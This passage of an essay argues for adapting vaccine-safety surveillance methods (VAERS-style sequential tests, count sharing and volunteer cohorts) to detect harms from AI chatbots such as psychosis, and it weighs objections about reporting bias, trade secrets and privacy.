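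The closest thing to a trial is a study of one hospital system's AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes from medical appointments. Clinicians submitted free-text comments about its mistakes, and researchers grouped the comments to find types of error that might endanger patients. This shows that such reports can be useful when trained staff check each note anyway. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, whose users may not recognise a harmful answer. The researchers also grouped the comments in hindsight, so they did not test how quickly a live system would raise a warning.

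*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) tested the speed of a related method by replaying VAERS reports of myocarditis in the order they arrived. Its sequential tests compared each group's share of the reports with its share of vaccinated people, and raised an alarm when the group was over-represented by more than a chosen factor, between 2 and 3. Depending on the test and the factor, they raised an alarm for men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, which was 5 to 14 weeks before the CDC posted its guidance.

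The earliest date is doubtful. The replay had used 34 reports by then, but officials who searched VAERS a day later found only 13 involving the heart muscle. The slower tests, which raised alarms from late March, are more believable.

A more basic weakness of the method is that young men would also be over-represented among coincidental cases of myocarditis. Officials would have known from the alarm which group to examine, but they would still have needed a background rate to show that the vaccine was responsible. The researchers also chose myocarditis already knowing it was linked to the vaccine, although they pointed out that published case reports could have prompted the choice.

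This test is attractive for AI because it needs only reports and the make-up of the user base, not medical records. It would work best where the provider knows who its users are, as a bank knows its loan applicants. A chatbot developer may have only a rough idea of its users' ages, and heavy users may report more problems because they see more answers.

### Objections to the vaccine model

Public reports about AI might be unreliable, because people could organise mass complaints against a company they disliked, or fail to report because they did not know they could. Dai and colleagues accepted both risks but thought that only a working system could show how serious they were. Experience with VAERS partly supports this view, since its incomplete reports still provided the warning that led to RotaShield's suspension. For AI, such reports would be more useful for deciding what to investigate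 than for estimating a risk.

Sharing counts instead of records, as the VSD does, would address much of the objection developers may raise about revealing trade secrets. An outside analyst could write a program for a developer to run on its logs, and get back the number of users in each age group who used a given version and later showed signs of a crisis. These counts would not disclose the model's weights or anyone's messages. Someone independent would have to confirm that the developer had run the program on all the relevant logs, which takes money and expertise. Gailmard and colleagues noted that the US government's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

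The analogy with vaccines is also weak in places, because a vaccine is a fixed product given on a known date, while a chatbot changes often and can do almost anything a user asks. Aviation safety methods are better suited to a break-in, because investigators can usually trace what happened from the records of that single event. Vaccine methods are needed for harms such as psychosis, where investigators cannot determine the cause from an individual case. Monitoring these harms still requires a background rate and a comparator, although the differences between chatbots and vaccines make it harder.

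Privacy is the strongest objection, because linking people's conversations to their medical records would create an unusually sensitive collection of data. Asking for volunteers would solve this. Sending only counts out of the developer's servers would not, since someone must first match each user to a patient. At the illustrative rate used earlier, about 45,000 volunteers followed for a year would have nine first episodes of psychosis by coincidence. If chatbot use doubled the rate, they would have 18, which is three standard deviations above the expected number. Volunteers may differ from other users, and a study of this size would miss a 10% increase. But it could find or rule out a large risk without giving anyone access to the conversations of people who had not agreed to take part.
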